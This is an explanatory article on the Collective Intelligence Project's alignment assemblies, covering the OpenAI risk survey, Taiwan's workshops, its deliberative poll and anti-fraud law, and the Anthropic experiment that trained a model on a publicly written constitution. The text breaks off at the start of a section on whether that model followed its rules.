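# Alignment assemblies: the Collective Intelligence Project's public input into AI

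## What an alignment assembly is and how it collects public views

An alignment assembly is a public consultation, held through online voting, discussion or both, to inform a particular decision about artificial intelligence (AI). The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit in the United States, introduced the format in 2023. It ran pilots that year with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. In AI research, "alignment" means getting systems to act according to human intentions and values. Democracy Technologies pointed out in *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley?* that people in the industry often pursue that goal without asking whose interests they mean.

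A handful of companies choose when to release an AI model, how much risk to accept and what principles its answers should follow. In *Alignment Assemblies*, an overview of the programme, the Collective Intelligence Project objects that such choices fall by default to a small percentage of the people they are likely to affect.

### The white paper and the proposal

Most accounts name two founders: Divya Siddarth, a political economist who had worked in Microsoft's Office of the CTO, and Saffron Huang, a former research engineer at the AI company DeepMind. The launch announcement also named Jasmine Wang. The three started the organisation in early 2023 by publishing a white paper. Foundations fund the work, and according to Democracy Technologies, the AI companies gave no money for the pilots and left editorial control with the nonprofit. By 2025, however, Huang was a researcher at Anthropic,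 according to The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*

In the white paper, the Collective Intelligence Project described a "transformative technology trilemma". It claimed that people who argue about powerful technologies tend to assume that society must give up either progress, public participation or safety. Those who give up safety trust markets and investors, and treat consumer choice as enough participation. Those who give up participation want to entrust dangerous technologies to a few companies or states, and the white paper's examples include proposals for global surveillance as a defence against catastrophe. Those who give up progress would slow or stop technical development so that power stays widely shared.

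This classification describes attitudes, and the white paper does not prove that the three goods really conflict. It expressed the hope that they do not, and proposed a "fourth path" that would keep all three through better ways of making collective decisions. The work had two parts. The first, "value elicitation", meant finding out what large groups of people want and combining their conflicting answers. The second meant rebuilding the institutions that develop technology, including their funding and ownership, so that they would act on those answers. The paper also acknowledged that many promising mechanisms existed only in theory, with little data on how well they work in practice, which was the reason for the pilots.

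The Collective Intelligence Project proposed alignment assemblies in 2023 in *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*. "Alignment" refers to bringing technology into line with collective values, and "assemblies" to gathering ordinary people, online or across a country, to talk about what they need and fear. The organisation considered the usual arrangement, in which engineers build technology, investors direct it and regulators deal with the problems afterwards, too slow and too coarse for AI, noting that societies were still arguing over the basics of social media. It wanted results in months, and it wanted to take public views directly to the few bodies with real power over AI, which it listed as the AI labs, their suppliers of hardware and computing, their investors, and policymakers.

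### A decision, an audience and a public

In *Aligning Technology Development with Public Input*, Huang described designing an assembly as a sequence of choices. The organisers pick a decision they want to influence and check that public input could improve it. They then choose whom to ask, what to ask and which tool to use. They combine the answers and present them to the people making the decision.

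Consultations often produce opinions that nobody can act on, and starting from a concrete decision is meant to prevent this. It also means that organisers have to translate public views into terms that fit the decision. The consultation with OpenAI was about evaluations, the tests that developers run to measure a model's risks. At an event described in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023), Siddarth said that one cannot simply ask people which evaluations they would design. The organisers instead asked what people wanted to make sure of if AI was to be safe for the public, and worked back from the replies. That is sensible, but it leaves considerable influence with whoever translates the replies into evaluations.

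The second requirement is a committed audience, meaning an institution that agrees beforehand to consider and answer the results, without promising to adopt them. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), OpenAI agreed to take part in a roundtable and to consider and respond to the findings. A company could keep that promise by replying politely and changing nothing, but outsiders could later compare its public answer with its conduct. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents deliberate at length and write recommendations, have a similar standard. DemocracyNext's guide for organisers, *Before the assembly*, asks the commissioning authority to commit publicly to responding. Partners can also agree to more, as Anthropic did when it undertook to train an experimental model on what the public produced.

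The third principle is to consult the public most relevant to the question. A town should ask its residents about AI in local services, and a global body should consult far more widely. The Collective Intelligence Project calls this subsidiarity, the idea that decisions belong at the level they affect. Early practice was looser, and companies with users all over the world consulted samples of Americans. Huang defended this in the interview with Scott by saying that there are many right audiences and one has to start somewhere.

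### Ranking, voting and deliberating

An invented example shows how the main methods differ. A town library plans to put a chatbot on its website and wants to know what residents think. The librarians write three seed statements for the first participants to vote on: the chatbot should tell people that it is a machine, keep no record of their questions, and pass medical questions to a librarian.

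Residents would compare these statements in pairs on All Our Ideas, a platform run by the Icelandic group Citizens Foundation. Each person sees two statements, picks the more important one, and gets another pair. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* stresses that participants can also add their own statements, which are then compared with the rest, making the tool a wiki survey. Suppose each of the three pairs comes up 20 times. The medical rule beats the machine rule 14 to 6 and the no-records rule 13 to 7, and the machine rule beats the no-records rule 12 to 8. The medical rule ranks first with 27 wins in 40 contests, followed by the machine rule with 18 and the no-records rule with 15. The Collective Intelligence Project calls its score, based on the ratio of wins to losses, a "Priority Score". In a real survey no voter gets through every pair (the 136 statements in the OpenAI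 consultation make 9,180 pairs), so the score combines many people's partial comparisons.

The method shows priorities well because it forces people to choose between things they may all like. For the same reason, it shows little about whether people approve of each option. In the library example, every resident might want the no-records rule even though it came last.

Polis, an open-source wiki-survey platform, shows participants one statement at a time, and they agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit new statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to existing ones. In its first pilot, which used Polis, the Collective Intelligence Project told participants who almost agreed with a statement to submit a rewritten version they did agree with. The votes form a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Polis applies a statistical technique called principal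 component analysis to find the few directions in which voters differ most, and uses them to place each person on a map. It then groups people who are close together on the map, using only their votes and no party or profile information.

Suppose 100 residents take part and the software finds a group of 60 and a group of 40.

| Statement | Group 1 (60 people) | Group 2 (40 people) | All residents | Group-aware consensus |
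|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people it is a machine | 54 agree (90%) | 32 agree (80%) | 86% | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 |
| Keep no record of questions | 57 agree (95%) | 8 agree (20%) | 65% | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 |

The last column shows the group-aware consensus score, which multiplies together the share of each group that agrees. Both statements would pass a simple majority vote, but their scores differ because low agreement in any one group lowers the product, however small that group is. Polis is therefore suited to finding views that the groups share, and it also shows where they disagree. The groups depend on the statements in the pool. If the librarians had asked mostly about opening hours, the town would have split into different groups.

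Whether to go by total votes or to protect minorities in this way is a question of fairness that software cannot settle. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) want the most powerful institutions and AI systems to follow "the will of humanity". They accept that this requires some rule for turning many wills into one decision, but take no firm position on which rule is right.

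Both wiki surveys record opinions more or less as people bring them, while deliberative polling tries to improve the opinions first. The library would ask a random sample of residents its questions, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups, and then ask the same questions again. Perhaps 65% want no records at the start and 45% at the end, because several people learned that the records help staff catch wrong answers. The second figure estimates what the town would think if everyone had time to look into the matter. The quality of that estimate depends on the briefing, and the library cannot be sure that the discussion caused the shift unless it also questions a comparison group that skipped the discussion.

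Deliberation is also slow and expensive, so the early alignment assemblies relied heavily on surveys. Huang told Scott that citizens' assemblies are very useful but run on a different timescale from technology companies, which need something lighter for their many smaller decisions. *‘Generative CI’ through Collective Response Systems* (2023) makes the same case for tools that put a prompt to a large group and process the responses. It presents them as a complement to deeper democratic processes and as a fallback where those are impossible. However, an online vote of this kind cannot be treated as considered opinion. Democracy Technologies judged that the pilots fell short of the usual standards for citizens' assemblies.

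### Constitutional AI

All these methods produce a ranking or a set of percentages, which somebody must still turn into a change in a product. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, shortens that step for decisions about how a model behaves. The developer writes a constitution, a list of principles in ordinary language. A model judges responses against those principles, for instance by choosing the more honest of two answers, and the developer uses the judgments to train the model. Anthropic took its original principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's user agreement and rules that DeepMind had written for a chatbot called Sparrow. In the more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, hired workers compare answers and the model learns from their choices, so its values are implicit in thousands of individual judgments. *Alignment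 as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a written constitution is easier for the public to understand and debate. The public can also write one. Training on the principles shapes the model's tendencies but does not guarantee that any given answer will follow them.

### The first pilots

The first alignment assembly took place at the end of March 2023, to coincide with the second Summit for Democracy, a White House initiative. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, hosted it with the Collective Intelligence Project to learn how policymakers around the world thought generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) would affect democracy. Participants voted and wrote statements on Polis, with prompts about knowledge and truth, relations between people, and how the technology might improve institutions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024)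 describes the participants as delegates to the summit, and Tang has mentioned Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among those present. But the project's *Share your views on Generative AI* invited any visitor to the web page to take part, and warned that the exercise "is not intended to be, and cannot be, fully representative".

Public argument about AI that spring was sharply divided between people who wanted to press ahead and people who wanted to slow down. But in *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, later the same year, Tang said that participants' votes showed more agreement than disagreement, and that they recognised deepfakes and disinformation around elections as a short-term risk whatever their other views. This is thin evidence about the public, because people who turn up to a consultation attached to a summit on democracy are likely to worry about elections, and the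 amount of consensus in any Polis exercise depends partly on how many statements people submit that are easy to agree with. The pilot also didn't meet the organisation's own first principle, because it served no particular decision. The organisers wanted a map of the debate for later consultations, and Tang says they passed the findings to leading labs and encouraged them to join more detailed discussions.

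In October 2023, Creative Commons held an assembly at its annual summit to ask how it should respond to AI developers' use of openly licensed work. The organisation publishes the free licences under which millions of people share text, pictures and music, and developers train models on a great deal of that material. A team made up mostly of Creative Commons staff ran the assembly on Polis, with support from the Collective Intelligence Project. According to Creative Commons' *What does the CC Community Think about Regulating Generative AI?*, 25 people cast 604 votes on 33 statements. All of them rejected the idea that the organisation should stay out of AI policy. Polis also identified three groups among the participants. The largest, with 36% of participants, supported nearly every proposed form of oversight, including political lobbying. The second, with 32%, cared most about traditional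 knowledge and a fair share of the profits, and the third, with 16%, wanted Creative Commons to stick to what it already did well. Both smaller groups opposed lobbying in the United States.

Among 25 people, those percentages represent nine, eight and four people. Creative Commons said the sample was too small to give a complete picture of its community, whose Slack workspace alone had over 22,000 members. It also suspected that the sample overrepresented Americans and Europeans.

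Accounts also differ on what the assembly produced. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI and the Commons* credits it with seven principles for regulating generative AI, while the organisation's roadmap counts six. Creative Commons (2024) traces a set of principles to a workshop it held before the summit with Open Future, a European think tank. It is safer to conclude that the assembly mapped disagreements within the community and that at least some of the principles came from elsewhere. Open Future's *Alignment Assembly Report Launch* (2024) describes a six-week online assembly that took its seed statements from the principles and borrowed the Collective Intelligence Project's method, as the founders had hoped others would.

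The other three partners of 2023 had larger decisions to make. With OpenAI as the committed audience, 1,000 Americans ranked what they wanted developers to ensure to make AI safe. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which had begun working with the nonprofit at the March summit, planned an online dialogue and deliberative workshops on how the country should respond to generative AI. With Anthropic, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the nonprofit's two founders ran the public input process and that Anthropic's researchers trained and tested a model on the result.

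## Asking the public about AI policy: the OpenAI survey and Taiwan's assemblies

The 1,000 Americans in the OpenAI survey ranked their priorities over two weeks in June 2023. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited a sample that matched the census on age, sex, income and region, and told participants that their answers would inform decisions at leading AI labs. The organisers wrote 92 seed statements, and participants added 44 that passed moderation, for a total of 136.

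### What the Americans ranked highest

The published priority scores run from 20 to 67. They are easiest to read as the percentage of paired contests a statement won, so a score of 50 would mean it won half of its contests, and 67 would mean it won about two-thirds.

| Rank | Statement (paraphrased) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People fully understand what AI systems are and how they work; relying too much on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
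| 2 | There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| 3 | Controls check facts, detect hate speech and violence, and stop answers to harmful questions | 64 |
| 4 | AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| 5 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and those with access to its development are open about what each part does | 63 |
| 135 | AI systems are free to speak as they wish, as people are | 33 |
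| 136 | Get rid of regulations and disclaimers and let AI run wild | 20 |

Participants wrote all of the top five statements, which favours wiki surveys, since a fixed questionnaire would have missed them. Some of these statements may also have ranked highly because they combine two or more popular ideas. Participants' statements also entered the pool later than the organisers'. If they appeared in fewer contests, chance would have pushed more of them towards the extremes of the ranking.

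The Collective Intelligence Project's first finding was that people want regulation and "categorically reject" a Wild West. The "run wild" statement came last, 13 points below the next-lowest, which supports the claim that people reject a Wild West. But the third-lowest statement, with a score of 35, called for regulating AI models like nuclear weapons. Participants evidently liked regulation in general but gave a severe version of it one of the lowest scores.

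The second finding was that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, some overlapping, and averaged the scores in each. Oversight, understanding and governance came first. Misuse came fourth, the highest of the categories about a particular kind of harm. Fear of heavy-handed regulation came last.

There are several reasons to doubt this finding. The Collective Intelligence Project cites the third, fourth and fifth statements as examples in its discussion of misuse, so three of the five most popular statements concern a specific type of risk. The first and fifth statements are only four points apart. The oversight and understanding categories contain five statements each, so replacing one statement that scored 60 with one that scored 40 would lower a category's average by four points. The organisers also wrote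 two-thirds of the statements and drew up the categories, so their wording strongly affected what each average measured.

A more basic problem is that general statements have an advantage over specific ones. Someone who fears scams and someone who fears biased software can both vote for better oversight, but only the first is likely to choose a statement about scams. Statements about governance could therefore win even if everyone's main concern was a specific harm. The survey does support the weaker conclusion that broad safeguards were popular and very few people preferred to have none.

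The third finding, that people want to avoid overreliance on technology they do not understand, rests largely on the top statement. That statement mentions both understanding and reliance, so it is unclear which of the two its voters had in mind. The category of statements directly about AI's effects on critical thinking, literacy and creativity ranked only twelfth of 15, although it contained just three statements.

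Better evidence on this point came from a roundtable with OpenAI. The organisers asked participants whether they wanted to say more, spoke to the first few who volunteered, and invited six. One compared ChatGPT to satellite navigation, which had stopped people from memorising routes, and said she saw herself "falling into that same trap". Another learned at the meeting that he could not teach a chatbot new traits simply by talking to it. Six volunteers cannot show how common such worries are, but they made it much clearer what people who used the word "overreliance" meant by it.

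### What OpenAI answered

The survey was meant to be about evaluations, but most of what people asked for had little to do with them. Only one of the six recommendations in the October 2023 final report was mainly about evaluations. The report also included OpenAI's reply.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|
| Monitor effects after release | Declared itself dedicated to understanding these effects and sharing insights about them; gave no monitoring plan |
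| Create evaluations for overreliance | Agreed that more thorough evaluation was necessary; promised no test or date |
| Show that companies enforce their usage policies | Did not address it |
| Share data on how people use the models | Offered general insights into the effects of AI; promised no usage data |
| Invest in public literacy and clear communication | Pointed to early efforts in its recent blog posts |
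| Create and empower forums for public input | Pointed to its grants for ten teams and its network of outside testers |

OpenAI therefore did what it had agreed to as a committed audience, and it had also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. The clearest concession in its reply was on overreliance, a risk it had already discussed in the documentation for GPT-4. The programmes it listed under public input were also under way before the report came out. At the end of the reply, OpenAI committed to research and partnerships "aligned with the report's recommendations", which is too vague to check. It did not name any decision in the reply that it had made differently because of the survey.

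### Taiwan's workshops of 2023

Taiwan offered a different test, because a government can act on public advice by making rules for every company. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs became an official partner of the Collective Intelligence Project in May 2023. In *The Ministry of Digital Affairs has Partnered with the International Organization* (2023), the ministry said it hoped the work would inform policymakers. The cabinet was drafting a basic law on AI at the time.

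The first step was a Polis survey. By 1 August, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes, about 21 each, according to *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Voters widely supported labelling the sources of AI-generated content (95% of 145 voters) and training public servants before they use AI (92% of 166). They were much less sure whether to trust a government that uses AI in its own work. Of the 48 who voted on that statement, 36% agreed, 5% disagreed, and more than half passed.

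A team from National Chengchi University used these results to choose six topics for workshops in Taipei in August and Tainan in September: AI inside government, regulation, identifying reliable information, open data, intellectual property, and education. The workshops drew 95 people in all. Each opened with a short play in which an employee enters an AI-generated picture in a photo competition and a judge finds other people's work in it. Participants then discussed the problems at tables of about ten and looked for policies to deal with them.

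At one session, participants asked whether workers or employers would gain from the labour that AI saves, and recommended regular public hearings and ways to trace the data behind AI output. They were willing to use AI as a coach, but wanted humans to stay involved in decisions. Participants at the other session strongly favoured compulsory marks on AI-generated work, along with courses in AI literacy. Across both sessions, most people wanted clear national rules so that companies would know the limits. These positions are reasonable, but they left officials to settle nearly all the details.

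The ministry admitted that the participants were not a cross-section of the country. Most had volunteered after contributing to its "Ideathon", an ideas competition, and the rest were experts and scholars it had invited. Over 60% worked in digital technology or design, and more than 87% were under 50. In the same account, the ministry called citizen participation of this kind a "legitimate foundation and primary reference for national governance", a claim that its description of the participants does not support.

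Its account also left open whether the discussions would have any tangible effect on policy. But in 2024 Tang said the process had helped create a constitution for training TAIDE, Taiwan's publicly backed language model. The published conclusions deal mostly with public policy and include little about how a chatbot should answer, so this link depends on Tang's word. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a separate project that Taiwanese participants also joined in 2023, run by Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute with funding from OpenAI.

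### The deliberative poll of March 2024

The ministry addressed some of these weaknesses the following spring. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online in 44 small groups for an afternoon of deliberative polling. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran the event on a Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab platform that manages speaking time and prompts quieter members to talk. Seven experts had advised on the briefing material. The groups questioned a panel of specialists, and participants answered a survey before and after.

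To find participants, the government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of 0.88%, as Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports. The organisers then chose among the respondents to match the population by sex, age and place of residence. They separately recruited about 50 digital professionals through companies and online networks.

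The ministry then weighted the survey answers by sex, age and region. If women are half the population but only 40 of 100 participants, weighting counts each woman's answer 1.25 times and each man's about 0.83 times. This works well for imbalances in the traits used, but it cannot correct for traits left out of the calculation, such as education and computer use at work. About 88% of those surveyed had at least a college education. The organisers had aimed for about half to need a computer or the internet at work, but 93% did.

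Weighting also can't do much about the reasons people replied. People who answer a government text about AI and give up a Saturday afternoon may trust the government more, or care more about technology, than neighbours of the same age and sex. Giving them extra weight would only amplify the difference. Nobody came from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu. The ministry planned to spread the islands' share over the other regions where necessary.

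The subject was "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people see online. The first of four questions was whether to strengthen self-regulation by large platforms or government supervision. The others were how platforms should use AI to analyse new threats to information integrity, to help users maintain it, and to raise its standards. For some of the proposals, the table shows the share of participants in support, meaning those who gave a rating of at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The "before" figures are derived from the changes that the ministry published.

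| Question | Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| 1 | The government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| 1 | The government should impose heavy fines for harmful use of AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| 1 | The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards, pending review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| 2 | Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | about 86% | 89% |
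| 2 | Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| 3 | Platforms' AI should draw on diverse sources | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| 3 | Platforms should suspend users who seriously break the standards, pending review | 91.8% | 86.9% |
| 4 | Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |
| 4 | Platforms should make it easy to report content or appeal | 90.3% | 81.9% |

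The assembly never settled its first question, who should bear primary responsibility. More than 85% of participants wanted platforms to bear it, and more than 85% wanted the government to. Participants rated the two separately, so they could agree with both. Almost everything on the list was popular before anyone had discussed it, so the high figures afterwards are weak evidence of what deliberation added.

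Support for most proposals fell after the discussion, with support for disclosing algorithms down 27.5 percentage points. Participants may have heard good arguments against disclosure, but the ministry did not explain the drop or report a comparison group that had skipped the discussion. Opinions of AI also became more mixed. The share who saw a positive effect on daily life rose by 9.3 points to 76.5%, and the share who saw a negative one rose by 18.8 points to 34.9%. On a short knowledge test, participants averaged about half a correct answer more than before. The ministry concluded that deliberation had made them cautious, which fits these numbers.

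### The dispute over the anti-fraud law

According to *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (Tang, 2025), Taiwan's deliberation began with a scam ad on Facebook in which an AI-generated Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, offered investment advice in Mandarin. Tang writes that citizens deliberated on what to do, parliament unanimously supported new laws "within months", and the scam ads were gone by 2025. In a talk, Tang added that more than 85% of the assembly were happy with a package of three ideas and the rest could live with it, so it became law.

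In 2024 the ministry made a smaller claim. It wrote that the event would "correspond" to a fraud prevention bill the cabinet had recently proposed, and that the bill was in line with public expectations. The ministry was describing a resemblance between the assembly's views and the bill, without claiming that one produced the other.

The dates are consistent with the assembly having had some influence. In April, the ministry took the assembly's concerns to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its report *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Is Committed to Promoting Trustworthy AI*. Meta and OpenAI agreed in principle to submit language models to the ministry's evaluation centre. The cabinet approved the anti-fraud package in May, and parliament passed it on 12 July, Taiwan News reported. Tang was still digital minister when the assembly met, and says legislators saw the results.

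But the survey questions in the ministry's report were about misinformation and AI-generated content, not whether platforms should check advertisers' identities or compensate people who lose money to scams. The report mentions no vote on a package of three ideas. The closest match is labelling, since the bill required advertisements to disclose deepfakes of people. Tang's claim that the 447 mirrored the population by education and occupation also conflicts with the ministry's figures.

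Taiwan was already regulating scam advertisements before the assembly. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), which draws on internal company documents, reports that a 2023 law ordered platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang described an "investment scam law" that made Facebook liable for victims' losses but did not fine it. That description fits the 2023 law better than the 2024 law. Reuters attributes the tougher rules to officials' frustration with Meta's slow response and does not mention the assembly. Most likely, the assembly gave ministers useful evidence of public support for a crackdown already under way. A claim that it did more would need evidence that a clause changed because of it.

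The law came into force on 31 July 2024 and imposes substantial duties. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the package would make foreign platforms register with the government, appoint a legal representative, disclose their advertising clients and remove scam content or face heavy fines. The ministry then issued detailed rules on verifying advertisers and, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*, designated four foreign operators that had to comply. Reuters found that officials told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company hurried to verify its advertisers.

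The ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation had cut investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. It had also introduced an AI system to scan Meta's ads, a public reporting site and partnerships with companies, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the law. Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. The two results are compatible because Meta measured the effect of verification alone, while the ministry's figures cover a year of several measures against particular kinds of ads.

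Fraud fell less sharply than the ads did. Daily cases of investment fraud fell from 186 in December 2024 to 90 in March 2025, according to official figures in TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025). Parliament still saw a need to raise the penalties for fraud again in December 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislative Yuan passes law amendments to increase fraud penalties* (2025). Some of the harm also moved abroad, because when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often to users in other countries.

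## Training a model on rules written by the public: the Anthropic experiment

In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic trained one model on a constitution drawn from public input and another on its existing constitution, keeping everything else the same. Comparing the two models can show the effect of the public input. The effect of assemblies on OpenAI and Taiwan's government can't be isolated this way, because many other things influenced their decisions.

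### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants also had to select generative AI or ChatGPT from two lists, one of topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and one of subjects they had read news about in the past four months. The organisers added this screen because pilots without it had attracted a lot of spam. The participants were therefore probably more interested in AI than most Americans. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but having heard of a product is a much weaker requirement than having recently read about it and discussed it.

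Participants voted on Polis under the heading "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" The organisers had modified the platform so that people had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements. The published average of 34 votes per person seems to be the number of votes per submitted statement. Moderation, mostly to remove duplicates, nonsense and rules that training could not act on, left 275 statements.

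Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups of 708 and 386 people. Huang and colleagues do not explain why these add up to more than 1,002. They then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus (GAC):

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

Here s is a statement, and each P is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees with it. A score of 1 means that everybody in every group agrees, and a score of 0 means that in at least one group nobody does. The 275 statements scored between 0.04 and 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

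A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. In the library example, the statement that the chatbot should tell people it is a machine scored 0.72 and would have narrowly missed. If both groups agreed at the same rate, each would need slightly more than 85% agreement. Even a very large majority could fall short. Suppose one group contains four-fifths of the voters, and 98% of that group agree but only 50% of the other group do. Overall agreement is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 88%, but the score is 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49. In the actual vote, a statement that put the common good above individual rights failed for lack of agreement across the groups, and so did one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

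The researchers arrived at the cut-off of 0.723 by counting the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and taking public statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 ideas as well. They were using Anthropic's training procedure unchanged and worried that it might not work with a constitution of a very different size. This was a sensible engineering reason, but it meant that a shorter document from Anthropic's staff would have let in fewer of the public's ideas. The cut-off was also not a general standard of consensus, because the score depended on the number of groups. If Polis had found three groups instead of two, 85% agreement in each would have produced a score of only 0.61.

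Next, the researchers merged statements that repeated each other and reworded them as training instructions. One participant wrote that AI should be "adaptable, accessible and flexible to people with disabilities". Another statement was only about accessibility, and a third was about understanding. The researchers combined the three into one sentence in the format that Constitutional AI uses, "Choose the response that…". The model that judged the training answers had to choose the one "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". The finished constitution had 75 principles.

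Huang and colleagues also scored how evenly each statement split the voters, as 1 minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed. The median score was 0.25, which a statement would get if 80% agreed and 5% disagreed. They suggested that public participation "could potentially transcend partisan divides". The votes show a lot of common ground, but much of it is on statements that hardly anyone would oppose, such as that AI should be respectful and should not lie.

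### How the two constitutions differed

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* includes both lists. The researchers labelled the principles by hand and estimated that the lists shared roughly half their concepts.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 75 | 58 |
| Origin | Statements by participants and organisers | Human rights declaration, industry practice, other developers' rules, staff |
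| Stronger emphasis | Objectivity, balance, accessibility | Avoiding harm and offence |
| Usual phrasing | More than half encourage good behaviour | Mostly discourages bad behaviour |
| Examples without a close match in the other list | Creativity; being accessible to people with disabilities | Suitability for children; not posing as a medical authority |

The organisers supplied some of the overlap. They had based seven of their 21 seed statements on Anthropic's constitution, and at least five of the seven reappear in the public constitution, either almost unchanged or merged with similar statements. Participants still had to vote for these statements, and they did not accept every seed statement. Those about respecting non-Western perspectives, not appearing to give official professional advice and supporting democracy are missing from the final list.

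The lists also differ in how they treat the long-term danger from AI. The last 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles are almost all about whether a model seems to threaten humanity or to want power, self-preservation or an identity of its own. The public constitution has a handful of principles on these subjects, including one that tells the model to choose the response with the "least jealousy towards humans". Other public principles tell it to choose the answer that is "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable". Participants could easily agree with those because they are so vague, which also makes them poor instructions for training.

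### Two models, one difference

Anthropic trained both models with the same data, settings, number of steps, random seeds, human feedback about helpfulness, and prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The researchers also tested Claude Instant 1.2, a model Anthropic already offered to the public, as a reference to check that their training had worked normally.

This is a good control for testing whether a different constitution produces a different model. It is much less informative about whether public authorship matters, because the constitutions also differed in length, wording and repetition. For example, "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's list, whereas the researchers removed repetition from the public one so that no idea would get extra weight. A third model, trained on a new constitution written by a different group of experts, would have helped separate the effect of asking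 the public from the effect of simply rewriting the rules.

| Test | What it measures | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge and language understanding, % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics, % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| BBQ | Reliance on stereotypes, in nine categories | Less biased in all nine | More biased in all nine |
| OpinionQA | Similarity to the opinions of American political groups | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | 2 to 3 points higher for every group |
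| Helpfulness | Elo score from human comparisons | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness | Elo score from human comparisons | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Training a model to behave differently can damage its other abilities. Here, the scores on MMLU and GSM8K were practically identical, so the public's rules did not make the model less capable.

The public constitution's clearest advantage was on BBQ, a test of social bias. A question might describe an old man and a young man in a shop and ask which of them was forgetful, without giving enough information to tell. A biased model picks the old man. The model trained on the public constitution relied less on stereotypes in every category. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which Huang and colleagues link to the principle about accessibility. The model was also less biased than Claude Instant in six of the nine categories.

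On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those of Americans in opinion surveys, the model trained on the public's rules resembled the public slightly less. The gap was about the same from "very conservative" to "very liberal", so the model had not moved towards either side. Huang and colleagues believe that it declined to give an opinion more often, and refusals differ from most human answers. That fits participants' request for an impartial chatbot. The same reluctance could explain part of the BBQ result, because the right response to an unanswerable question is to say that there isn't enough information. The nine improvements may therefore have a common cause, and are weaker evidence than nine independent tests would be.

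To test helpfulness and harmlessness, the researchers had paid raters talk to two models at once and choose the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. They converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, and set Claude Instant at zero. The two-point difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant, while the 22-point difference in harmlessness was barely significant. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

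Huang and colleagues report that last result confusingly. In their table, they label the measure "Harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning. In the text, they call it harmlessness, but then interpret the result as people finding the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more helpful. Raters picked the response they preferred, so a higher score should be better, and the model with Anthropic's constitution was most likely slightly more harmless. This would not be surprising, given how many of that constitution's principles are about avoiding harm.

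The public summaries left out the only statistically significant result in the human comparisons of the two models, a small difference in favour of the one trained on Anthropic's own rules. Most users would never notice a difference of this size. In a December 2023 memo on the work of Huang and colleagues, Anthropic told policymakers that people had found the models "equally helpful and harmless". The Collective Intelligence Project also described the two as performing equivalently on these measures and called the experiment a success.

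### Whether the model followed its rules

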